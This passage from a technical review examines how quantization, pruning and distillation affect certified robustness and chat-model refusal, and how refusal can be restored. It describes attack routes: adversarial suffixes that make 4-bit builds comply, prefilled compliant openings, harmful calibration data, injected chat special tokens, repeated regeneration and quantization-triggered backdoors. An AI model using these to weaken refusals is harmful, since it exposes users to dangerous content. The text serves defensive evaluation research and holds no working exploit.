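The largest gap in the table is at 8 bits, where SABR keeps almost no certified accuracy. That gap is probably due more to the conversion than to ordinary quantization, because SABR has already lost 23 points of certified accuracy at 16 bits. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers have about three significant decimal digits, so storing a weight of 0.3 this way changes it by at most about 0.0001. The same kind of network lost only 0.6 points when half its individual weights were deleted.

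Clean accuracy also fell by 7 points at 16 bits, and measuring it requires no verifier, so a verifier that handles low-precision numbers poorly can't be the whole explanation. Something in the conversion seems to have changed the network's calculations much more than rounding the weights would. Poorly chosen activation ranges or mishandled normalization layers could be the cause. Xu and Singh give a general formula for uniform quantization, but they don't say how they chose the scales for this baseline, whether they rounded activations, or whether they used calibration data.

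Their test of different values of $\eta$ raises the same suspicion. A CACTUS network trained with $\eta = 0.1$ had 36.27% certified accuracy before compression but 16.72% at 8 bits. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, 8-bit rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004, about 1/25 of the change allowed for in training. Either the search found weak perturbations, or the conversion did more than round weights. Raising $\eta$ to 0.25 gave the results in the table, and raising it to 1 reduced uncompressed accuracy to 21.25% / 15.42%.

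Losses were much smaller in the paper's other experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, 8-bit quantization reduced SABR's certified accuracy from 18.67% to 16.45%, and CACTUS led by 0.89 points. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy at 8 bits was 41.23%, and CACTUS led by 3.55 points. A developer should expect a benefit closer to these figures than to the 28 points in the main comparison, and should first check that a standard 8-bit conversion harms the certified network.

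### Baselines that train for compression

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) introduces QA-IBP, which computes intervals through the integer arithmetic the device will perform. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding both ends of an interval gives valid bounds on the rounded result. Training ignores the rounding when computing weight updates, as Apple's training does. A matching verifier repeatedly splits the set of possible inputs until it proves the network robust or finds an attack. It eventually finishes because an 8-bit image has finitely many variants.

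This covers rounded activations as well as rounded weights. Phones that use integer arithmetic throughout need both, because a certificate for rounded weights with exact arithmetic would not cover them. Xu and Singh certified their networks with αβ-CROWN, a general verifier, and don't explain how they accounted for rounded activations.

QA-IBP is less accurate on harder images. Lechner and colleagues reached 95.6% certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 4 integer steps per pixel, but only 30.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. With less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), clean accuracy rose to 83.1% but certified accuracy fell to zero. They traced this to the upper limit on 8-bit activations. When the interval bounds reach that limit, clamping makes their gradient zero and the network stops learning from them.

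In Xu and Singh's reproduction at 8/255, QA-IBP had 32.57% clean and 20.75% certified accuracy at 8 bits. Its certified accuracy was about 8 points lower than CACTUS's, even though quantization lowered it by only 1.8 points, compared with 3.8 for CACTUS. CACTUS leads because its certified accuracy was 10 points higher before quantization, perhaps largely because of SABR's smaller boxes. A fairer test of CACTUS's weight perturbation would combine QA-IBP's integer bounds with those boxes.

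NRSLoss deals with pruning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, start from the observation that removing weights can tighten interval bounds, since the radius of a layer's output depends on the sum of its absolute weights. Pruning can also reduce the number of unstable neurons, whose input may be positive or negative depending on the attack. A neuron of the usual type outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so a verifier has to consider both cases. NRSLoss penalises instability with

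$$-\tanh\!\left(1 + \frac{l\,u}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the bounds on the neuron's input and $\gamma$ is a trained scale that indicates its importance. The penalty is largest for unstable neurons of little importance. After training with it, the developer deletes the smallest weights, returns the others to their initial values and trains again, over several rounds.

Pruning can make robustness easier to prove while making the network less robust. Li and colleagues removed 97% of the weights from an adversarially trained network in one CIFAR-10 test with a perturbation limit of 2/255. Certified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 23.5%, but accuracy under attack fell from 68.6% to 55.4%. Someone comparing compressed models on certified accuracy alone would miss that loss.

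With certified training at the same perturbation size, certified accuracy was 43.0% for the dense network, 50.1% for plain magnitude pruning with retraining, 48.3% for HYDRA and 51.2% for NRSLoss. Plain pruning therefore beat HYDRA and achieved most of the gain over the dense network without a stability penalty or a robust search for the mask. At 8/255 the gains were smaller, with 29.3% for the dense network, 29.8% for magnitude pruning, 29.5% for HYDRA and 31.5% for NRSLoss. Each test used only 200 images and reported the best sparsity, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

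At 8/255 and 70% sparsity, Xu and Singh report certified accuracy of 26.31% for HYDRA and 30.56% for NRSLoss. The unstructured version of CACTUS scores about 2 points higher than NRSLoss, and the structured version scores about the same as NRSLoss. As with QA-IBP, the starting points differ. Xu and Singh say they started both pruning baselines from SABR networks, but they list unpruned accuracies of only 29.12% for HYDRA and 30.44% for NRSLoss, compared with 35.13% for SABR. Pruning did not lower NRSLoss's accuracy, so its shortfall against SABR has another cause, perhaps the reproduction.

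Differences of this size could also come from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave several certified-training methods the same tuning budget and often found better settings than the published ones, including for SABR. They recommend comparing Pareto fronts of clean and certified accuracy, because a single setting can make either method look better.

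### One network for several builds

With CACTUS, a developer who supports several phones can train one network and prune it to different sizes without retraining. Xu and Singh report that training took 296 minutes for SABR, 416 for CACTUS with pruning and 365 for CACTUS with quantization. Training on three fixed sparsities in every batch took 623 minutes and gave slightly lower accuracy at 70% sparsity than using one random sparsity. At 99% sparsity, however, CACTUS had 19.87% clean and 8.45% certified accuracy, too low to be useful.

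Training for pruning and quantization together costs some accuracy on each:

| Version tested | Trained for pruning | Trained for quantization | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 51.97% / 34.76% | 51.27% / 32.65% | 50.11% / 31.87% |
| 70% removed | 51.94% / 32.46% | 45.62% / 27.94% | 48.63% / 31.20% |
| 8-bit | 38.16% / 21.64% | 49.16% / 28.81% | 42.62% / 27.51% |

The combined network loses 1.3 points of certified accuracy compared with the specialised networks after either kind of compression. Clean accuracy drops more, by 3.3 points after pruning and 6.5 at 8 bits. Xu and Singh don't report results for a network that is both pruned and quantized, though such a network would benefit most from combined training. A developer who wants to ship one would have to certify it separately.

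## What quantization does to refusal in chat models

No proof can establish that a chat model will refuse harmful requests, so researchers give the quantized model and the original the same prompts and compare their responses. These studies reach different conclusions about whether 4-bit quantization weakens refusal, strengthens it or has no effect. They used different models, rounding methods, prompts and definitions of a refusal, and any of these differences can change the result.

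### Builds that kept their quality but refused less

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar compared 51 builds, each pairing one of six models (roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters) with one of several GGUF encodings or with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. In nine builds, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while output quality changed by less than two points. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ, out of 11 such builds tested. Each cell below gives the change in refusal, then the change in BERTScore (a measure of how closely an answer matches a reference text), in percentage points.

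| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 / +8.3 | −68.2 / +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 / −0.8 | −20.9 / 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 / −1.5 | −12.3 / −0.3 |
| Phi-2 | No build | −55.5 / +3.2 |

The other two were GGUF files in 3-bit and 2-bit encodings. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. A better quality measure wouldn't have helped, because each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

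Refusal rates changed much less in GGUF builds at 4 bits. When a language model judged the replies, no build in the popular Q4_K_M encoding differed from its original by more than 2.73 points, while the largest changes were 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. The table's figures come from a separate, direct measure of refusal. Refusal rates depend heavily on how they are measured. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the rate from the judge and the rate from a search for typical refusal phrases differed by 65 points. But when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, the classification of all nine builds stayed the same. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety tests.

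The AWQ and GPTQ losses may not come entirely from rounding. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and used other software for AWQ and GPTQ, and the number of builds at each level suggests the baselines were GGUF files. If the programs formatted prompts differently, that could have changed refusal too. An 8-point gain in BERTScore is also suspicious, because rounding weights shouldn't make answers that much better. These doubts apply less to comparisons within the GGUF series, where refusal fell substantially only at 2 or 3 bits.

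### Studies that found little change

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion, also with AWQ, in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 replies. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token; at zero, it always picks the most likely one.) Attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine 4-bit AWQ models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

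In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) found even less change with NF4, a 4-bit format whose sixteen values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. They gave each of six models 313 harmful requests. No model produced a larger share of harmful replies at 4 bits than at 16. For example, the share fell from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and stayed at 4.8% for Qwen3-4B.

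Results for the same two Qwen models look worse in *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026). On 300 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, the share that Qwen3-4B fulfilled rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with INT4, a simpler 4-bit format, but fell to 11.0% with AWQ. Changes this small could be due to chance, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The rate at which the model went along with requests for deception rose from 42.7% to 53.7% with INT4, which is harder to attribute to chance.

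Quantizing Qwen3-1.7B to INT4 raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, for example, the model produced a repetitive loop about insinuations. The judge may have counted some of this text as fulfilment simply because it contained no refusal. The quantized model may have been dangerous for some requests, but it was also too damaged to ship. A quality check would have caught this, since its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

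Agnihotri and colleagues also looked for a suffix that would make the INT4 build comply with harmful requests while the original refused. Their 20-token suffix widened the gap in compliance on new harmful requests from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points. It lowered the original's compliance from 35.9% to 32.6% and raised the INT4 build's from 44.1% to 46.2%, so most of the widening came from the original. The attack is therefore weak, but someone who tested the suffix only on the original would have found it harmless.

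### The effect of sampling

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists an attack success rate of 0.3% for the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and 42.4% for its 4-bit AWQ build. The AWQ figure is much quoted, usually against the 0.3% baseline, but the paper measured it under altered sampling, with the temperature raised to 0.95. The better baseline is 29.8%, the uncompressed model's score under those same conditions. Quantization therefore accounts for 12.6 percentage points of the increase, and sampling for most of the rest.

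The 8-bit build scored 39.1%, almost as high as the 4-bit build, which is surprising given how little 8-bit rounding changes the weights. For Gemma-7B, attack success under altered sampling rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the AWQ builds under default sampling, so we can't tell whether quantization would have weakened refusal in that setting.

Prasad and Pal varied the two factors separately and found that their combined effect was usually no worse than the sum of their separate effects. Raising the temperature made individual decisions much less stable. At a temperature of 1.0, up to 53% of them flipped, even where the average attack success rate hardly changed. A user who can press "regenerate" can exploit that instability. If a model fulfils a request with probability 0.1 on each attempt, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds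 with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not affect the comparison. The first test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model write its whole reply. The second used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, taken from a copy of the model with its refusal removed. The second test measures how easily a model can be kept complying once it has started.

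The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, and showed no change when the test supplied the opening. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of the supplied openings, up from 18.0% for the original, but showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's increase in compliance is uncertain. Kaya measured an increase of 6.2 points with an automatic judge, but estimated 19.4 points (confidence interval 6 to 33) after labelling 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which build had produced which. Many replies were cut off at 128 tokens just as they began to comply, and the automatic judge often missed these.

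The quantized Llama-3.2-3B refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not simply become safer. Its refusal rate for ordinary safe requests hardly changed. Quantization seems to have made it more likely to refuse requests in that style, regardless of their content. The other models refused some harmless requests less often. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate for ordinary safe requests fell from 26.0% to 19.6%, though the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

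Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B conflict with Kadadekar's. Kadadekar's AWQ build of this model lost 22.7 points of refusal on plain harmful requests, while Kaya's AWQ build, made with different software, showed no significant change on jailbreaks. Kaya's GPTQ build complied 5.2 points *less* often than the original, while Kadadekar's lost 20.9 points of refusal. The prompts differ, so both sets of results could be right, but the rounding method alone clearly doesn't determine the outcome. The two studies agree only on Q4_K_M, which didn't change refusal in either of the models Kaya tested it on.

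### Same size of error, different pattern

Quantizing a model to 4 bits is one of many ways to change its weights by a given amount. Refusal might be fragile enough that any change of that size would weaken it in one model and strengthen it in another. The direction would then depend on the model, and a developer could expect every build of similar precision to shift refusal in the same direction. Alternatively, the direction might depend on which weights happened to be rounded up or down.

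Kaya separated these explanations by constructing false rounding errors. Let $E = Q(W) - W$ be the difference between the rounded weights and the originals. On the grid used earlier, 0.337 rounds to 0.3, so its error is −0.037. The mirror-image build, $W - E$, gives this weight an error of +0.037 instead, so it becomes 0.374. Other builds shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, or replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same overall size in each row. Two more used half and twice the real error. Each model took the test in which its real 4-bit build had shifted, with these changes in percentage points:

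| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If only size mattered, the mirror image would have moved each model the same way as the real error. Its estimate had the opposite sign in both models, and the random errors averaged close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B). The shift also grew roughly in proportion to the real error. A measured shift can be split into a part that reverses with the error and a part that does not:

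$$\frac{f(E) - f(-E)}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{f(E) + f(-E)}{2}$$

For Llama-3.2-3B, the part of the shift that reverses is $(-10.3 - 3.7)/2 = -7.0$ points, and the part that doesn't is $(-10.3 + 3.7)/2 = -3.3$ points. Up to a third of the shift could therefore be a general response to disturbance. The shuffled errors suggest something similar, since they produced an average shift of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. For Qwen2.5-3B, the part that reverses is 4.6 points out of 6.2.

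The experiment suggests that each pattern of errors has its own effect, which the size of the errors does not predict. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies, because two programs that round the same model to 4 bits produce different errors. The experiment doesn't show that rounding is more harmful than random noise. One Gaussian build of Llama-3.2-3B made it 6.5 points more compliant, and Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shifted. (Four controls for Qwen3-4B, whose real build had not shifted, each changed its harmful continuations by at most 1.1 points.) With only six random draws per model, the range of possible effects is still poorly known.

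Ordinary quality checks can miss quantization's effect on refusal. Applying half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B raised its perplexity on the original model's harmless replies by about 0.5%, but reduced the share of jailbreak prompts it fulfilled by 5.8 percentage points. Conversely, MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, worsened Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other usable format did, but left its harmful continuations almost unchanged.

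### Proposed mechanisms

Three features of chat models could make refusal sensitive to rounding. They help explain why some replies change, but none reliably predicts which quantized models will refuse less.

Qi and colleagues, whose earlier work Kaya cites, found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with "I can't" tends to keep refusing, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to keep complying, so rounding could change whether a model refuses by changing only one early token. Llama-3.2-3B fits this account, because its shift disappeared when Kaya supplied the opening "Sure, here is" on the same jailbreak prompts. Qwen2.5-3B fits less well, because its harmful continuations increased even when the test supplied the early tokens.

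Kadadekar tried to predict which builds were dangerous from the change in uncertainty about the first token, but found no difference in this change between dangerous and harmless builds. However, builds that lost refusal tended to begin their replies in more varied ways, and a screening index is based on this tendency.

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activations, the refusal direction, largely controls refusal. Researchers commonly estimate it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If $r$ is that direction and $h$ is the model's activation just before it replies, the projection $h \cdot r / \|r\|$ measures how far the model has moved towards refusing.

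Rounding hardly rotates the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized directions stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build that Kadadekar examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. A smaller projection onto that direction is a more plausible explanation for lost refusals, but it still predicts behaviour poorly. In Kaya's tests, the projection fell for Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build, as expected, but it fell further on the jailbreak prompts, where behaviour did not change significantly. Across 15 real and artificial builds of that model, the correlation between projection and compliance was not significant. The correlation was significant for Llama-3.2-3B ($\rho = -0.54$, $p = 0.047$), though the build with twice the error moved the opposite way from expected.

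Prosvirnin and colleagues examined a different internal signal, the words a model is ready to use before it starts to reply. In the three ordinary Qwen models, 4-bit rounding shifted words associated with compliance towards the harmful requests. They interpret this as a hidden weakness that a behavioural test misses. They may be right, but the share of harmful replies did not rise in any of the three models, so the signal has not been shown to warn of harmful behaviour.

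A model's refusal margin, $m$, is how strongly it prefers refusing over complying at the decisive token, and it refuses when $m$ is positive. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, treats rounding as random noise added to such a margin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a refusal with $m = 0.5$ flips about 31% of the time and one with $m = 3$ about 0.1% of the time. The agents' errors fit this noise model, as only 0.18% of the failures after quantization were new. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same pattern in questions about social bias, where uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

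Wu and colleagues, whose study of 16 language models *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes, propose instead that rounding shrinks margins:

$$m' \approx c\,m + b, \qquad c < 1$$

With $b = 0$, shrinkage alone never changes the most likely choice, because the margin keeps its sign, but it can change the output when the model samples. If refusing and complying are the only options, the probability of complying at temperature $T$ is $1/(1 + e^{m/T})$. At $T = 1$, shrinking a margin of 3 by a fifth raises that probability from 4.7% to 8.3%, the same effect as raising the temperature to 1.25. The formula did not hold for the small classifier in *Sirius-Tiamat*. Rounding left $c$ close to 1, lowered all margins by a roughly constant amount and added noise that grew as the number of bits decreased, although decisions with small margins were still the most likely to flip.

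Margins therefore help predict which decisions will change, but not whether refusals will rise or fall overall. Noise turns some refusals into compliance and some compliance into refusals, and these changes can cancel out. The estimates for Kaya's mirror-image builds and the real builds moved in opposite directions, even though both sets of builds started from the same margins.

Kadadekar tested two other predictors, but neither separated dangerous builds from the rest. One was the change in the model's confidence. The other was the amount of rounding error in neurons that respond more strongly to harmful requests. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, which might help explain why refusal is vulnerable, but the ratio was about the same in builds that kept their refusals.

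### Calibration data

A developer who quantizes a model often supplies example text, and that text can do more damage than the rounding. Chen and colleagues compared three sets of ten examples. One contained ordinary conversations, one paired inoffensive instructions with replies designed to make the model obedient, and one paired harmful requests with harmful answers. These are the attack success rates of the resulting 4-bit builds of Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose original scored 0.3%:

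| Method | Ordinary examples | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Some of these figures differ from those in the paper's text, which gives 83.7% for LLM-QAT with directly harmful examples, but both show the same pattern. The indirectly harmful set is more worrying in practice, because a filter that looks for dangerous requests might miss it.

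All three methods also fine-tune the model on the examples. AQLM does so after rounding, LLM-QAT applies rounding while training all the weights, and QLoRA trains a small adapter on top of a 4-bit model. The rise may come mostly from fine-tuning, which can weaken refusal without any quantization. The study would have needed an uncompressed model fine-tuned on the same ten examples to separate the effects of fine-tuning and quantization.

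AWQ and standard GPTQ use calibration text only to decide how to round, which gives bad examples much less influence. How much influence remains is unclear, because Chen and colleagues treat AWQ as needing no such data, although it does use some to find the weights that multiply large inputs. A developer who receives a build from someone else should ask what text went into it and whether any step trained the weights. A supplier may also have hidden one of the quantization-triggered backdoors mentioned earlier, which *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated in language models.

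### Chat format and the attention cache

Quantization can interfere with refusal and also with the chat format, which uses special tokens to separate the user's turn from the model's. In Kaya's tests, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and wrote the user's next message itself in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts. The original model and the other builds tested never did this. The problem persisted when the same rounded weights ran at 16-bit precision, so the rounding caused it, not the software.

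Kaya reports that *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested the security of GGUF builds by writing the start of a compliant reply into the model's turn, and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. These failures matter most for apps that let outside text reach the model's turn, for example by pasting a web page into the prompt without removing special tokens.

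Developers can also quantize the conversation cache separately from the weights, as Apple does. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). On 320 harmful requests, a 4-bit cache turned 0.4% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals into compliance, but 13.3% of DeepSeek-7B's and 20.2% of Mistral-7B's. At 3 bits, Gemma-2-9B still lost only 2.6% of its refusals, while DeepSeek-7B lost 56.6%. Llama-3.1-8B refused more often overall with a 3-bit cache, even though it complied with 12% of the requests it had originally refused. An 8-bit cache caused smaller losses, from 0.9% to 10% in the models with published figures. Testing a build with a 16-bit cache therefore doesn't measure how reliably it will refuse when shipped with a 4-bit one.

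### Pruning and distillation

There is much less recent evidence on the other two kinds of compression. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that pruning quickly broke refusal in some small models, but Gemma-2-2B's refusal fell by at most 2% even with 20% of its weights removed. The paper attributes the failures to magnitude pruning, which deletes small weights on which refusal depends. This is plausible, since safety training usually comes last and makes small adjustments, but Gemma's result shows that refusal doesn't always depend on such weights. Sparsity of 20% is also mild by the standards of image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about heavier pruning.

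*LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024), an older survey, warns that distilling a model into a smaller one can substantially weaken safety, and advises fine-tuning the student again afterwards. One likely reason is that the student learns only from the teacher's answers to the training prompts, so if none of those prompts are harmful requests, it never sees a refusal to imitate. The order of steps therefore matters. In Apple's pipeline, the training after distillation could still teach the student to refuse, but any damage from the later 2-bit rounding had to be prevented during the rounding or repaired afterwards.

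## Restoring refusal after quantization or preserving it during quantization

A developer whose quantized chat model refuses too few harmful requests can retrain the quantized model, change the objective that guides the rounding, or strengthen refusal in the original model before quantizing it. Switching to a different quantized build is often the easiest remedy, since refusal shifted little in most of the Q4_K_M files described above. The methods below matter when no ordinary build refuses enough, or when the device needs a format that does more damage, such as 4-bit activations.

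### Repairing the quantized model

Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to copy refusal back from the original model. The developer gives the original and the quantized model the same prompts and records both replies. The original's reply $y_w$ counts as preferred and the quantized model's reply $y_l$ as dispreferred, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other:

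$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{Q}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{Q}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_Q(y|x)$ is the probability that the model under repair gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $Q_0$ is the quantized model before the repair, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from $Q_0$.

Q-resafe labels the original model's reply as the better one. If both replies are identical, the two terms cancel and the pair has no effect. If quantization has made the model more cautious, some labels favour the worse reply. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled fewer jailbreak prompts than the original model, so on some of those prompts Q-resafe would train it towards the original's harmful answer. A developer can avoid this by dropping pairs in which the original complied with a harmful request.

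Q-resafe updates only the weights that it scores as safety-critical. The score is $|w \cdot \partial \ell / \partial w|$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on a reply, averaged over the calibration prompts. It estimates how much that loss would change if the weight became zero. Training selects the top share $\tau$ of the weights and repeats the selection every 1,000 steps. An adapter, written as a product of two matrices $AB$, holds the changes, and a mask $M$ confines them to the selected weights:

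$$Q = Q_0 + \mathrm{Quant}(M \odot AB)$$

Rounding the update keeps the result in a low-precision format, although, as noted earlier, it can also erase small corrections.

The selection is less selective than the name suggests, because the default $\tau$ is 0.6. These are the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat after one pass through a set of ordinary conversations:

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours |
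|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | None |

Updating a fifth of the weights removes most of the harm, but approaching the original model's 0.3% requires updating more than half. The high rate in the last row shows only what happens without any repair, although Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence for their way of identifying weights. Testing the score they use to choose weights would require updating the same share of randomly chosen weights for comparison.

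Ordinary DPO, without the selection mask, worked about as well as Q-resafe. Both methods reduced the attack success rate to 2.4% on a QLoRA build, and on an LLM-QAT build DPO reached 1.5% and Q-resafe 1.6%. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU hours on each build, while DPO took 3.8 on the first and 9.6 on the second. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the preference pairs, while the mask saves time. Q-resafe was less effective at lower precision, with attack success rates of 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

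In an appendix experiment, fine-tuning the *uncompressed* Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten directly harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. The 4-bit builds calibrated on harmful examples, described earlier, reached 71% to 85%, so most of that damage came from fine-tuning, not rounding. Q-resafe ended at 13.5% on the same data, which is a large improvement but still much less safe than the original model.

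Another version of Q-resafe involves no training. It keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes protection of a similar kind. At a temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate was 29.8% for the uncompressed model, 37.1% for AWQ and 30.6% with the protected weights. (In this more detailed comparison, the 42.4% quoted earlier for AWQ belongs to a different sampling setting, in which the original scored 25.1% and the protected build 25.0%.)

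The model's memory use depends on how many weights stay at 16 bits, which Chen and colleagues don't state for this test. Keeping 5% of weights at 16 bits would raise the average from 4 to 4.6 bits per weight. Keeping 60%, the default in the training version, would raise it to 11.2 bits, and the model might no longer fit on a phone.

Both versions kept most of the original's scores on two general chat benchmarks. Neither benchmark is designed to count refusals of harmless requests, so a developer would have to measure those separately.

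### Changing what quantization optimises

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that restoring refusal after quantization doesn't fix the cause, which is that the quantization objective has no term for refusal. Their alternative, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), adds one. They tested CAQ with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), which usually does more damage than quantizing only the weights.

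CAQ doesn't train the weights. It inserts an invertible matrix $T$ into each layer:

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

$T$ cancels out when nothing is rounded, so the layer computes exactly what it did before, but rounding introduces errors that depend on which numbers $T$ makes large. AWQ's doubling of a weight and halving of its input is a simple example of such a $T$. CAQ trains the scalings and rotations of an existing method, OSTQuant, on 128 passages from Wikipedia, then uses GPTQ for the rounding.

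The training loss compares the quantized model $Q$ with the chat model and also with the pretrained model from which developers made the chat model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{top}} \,\|\, p_Q^{\text{top}}\big) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{pre}}^{\text{diff}} \,\|\, p_Q^{\text{diff}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

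KL measures how far the distribution $q$ is from $p$, and is zero when they match. The first term pulls $Q$ towards the chat model on the 500 next tokens that are most likely under the chat model. The second pushes $Q$ away from the pretrained model on the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two reference models. Each term rescales the probabilities of its 500 tokens to add up to 1. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.75.

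The push is only a rough proxy for refusal, because chat training also changes tone and formatting, and Wikipedia passages contain few requests that a model should refuse. But it makes CAQ easy to use, since the developer needs only the pretrained model, not harmful prompts.

Wee and colleagues evaluated CAQ mainly on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories:

| Model | Uncompressed | Best ordinary W4A4 method | CAQ |
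|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer, for example about a medical hazard, not whether it refuses a harmful request. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores rose by far the most on questions about privacy and property, from 50.0 to 58.4, and hardly changed on physical health. A plot of attack success gives more direct evidence about refusal, and CAQ does best there too, but the plot covers only Qwen2-7B.

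The smaller leads may be noise. When Wee and colleagues varied the number of tokens in the push term on Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 58.4 with 10 tokens, 57.4 with 50, 59.1 with 100 and 60.1 with 500. Varying $\alpha$ gave 58.7 at 0.2, 58.1 at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1. Neighbouring settings differ by one or two points with no steady trend, and the headline result of 60.1 is the best of these runs on the same test used to compare the settings. The 0.3-point lead on Qwen2-7B therefore means little. The lead on Llama-3.1-8B is more likely to be real, but it shrinks to 2.1 points against a plain KL loss in the same framework, which scored 58.0.

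CAQ took about 26 minutes to quantize Llama-2-7B on one data-centre GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. CAQ adds no delay on the device because the developer merges $T$ into the weights.

### A loss with no lower bound

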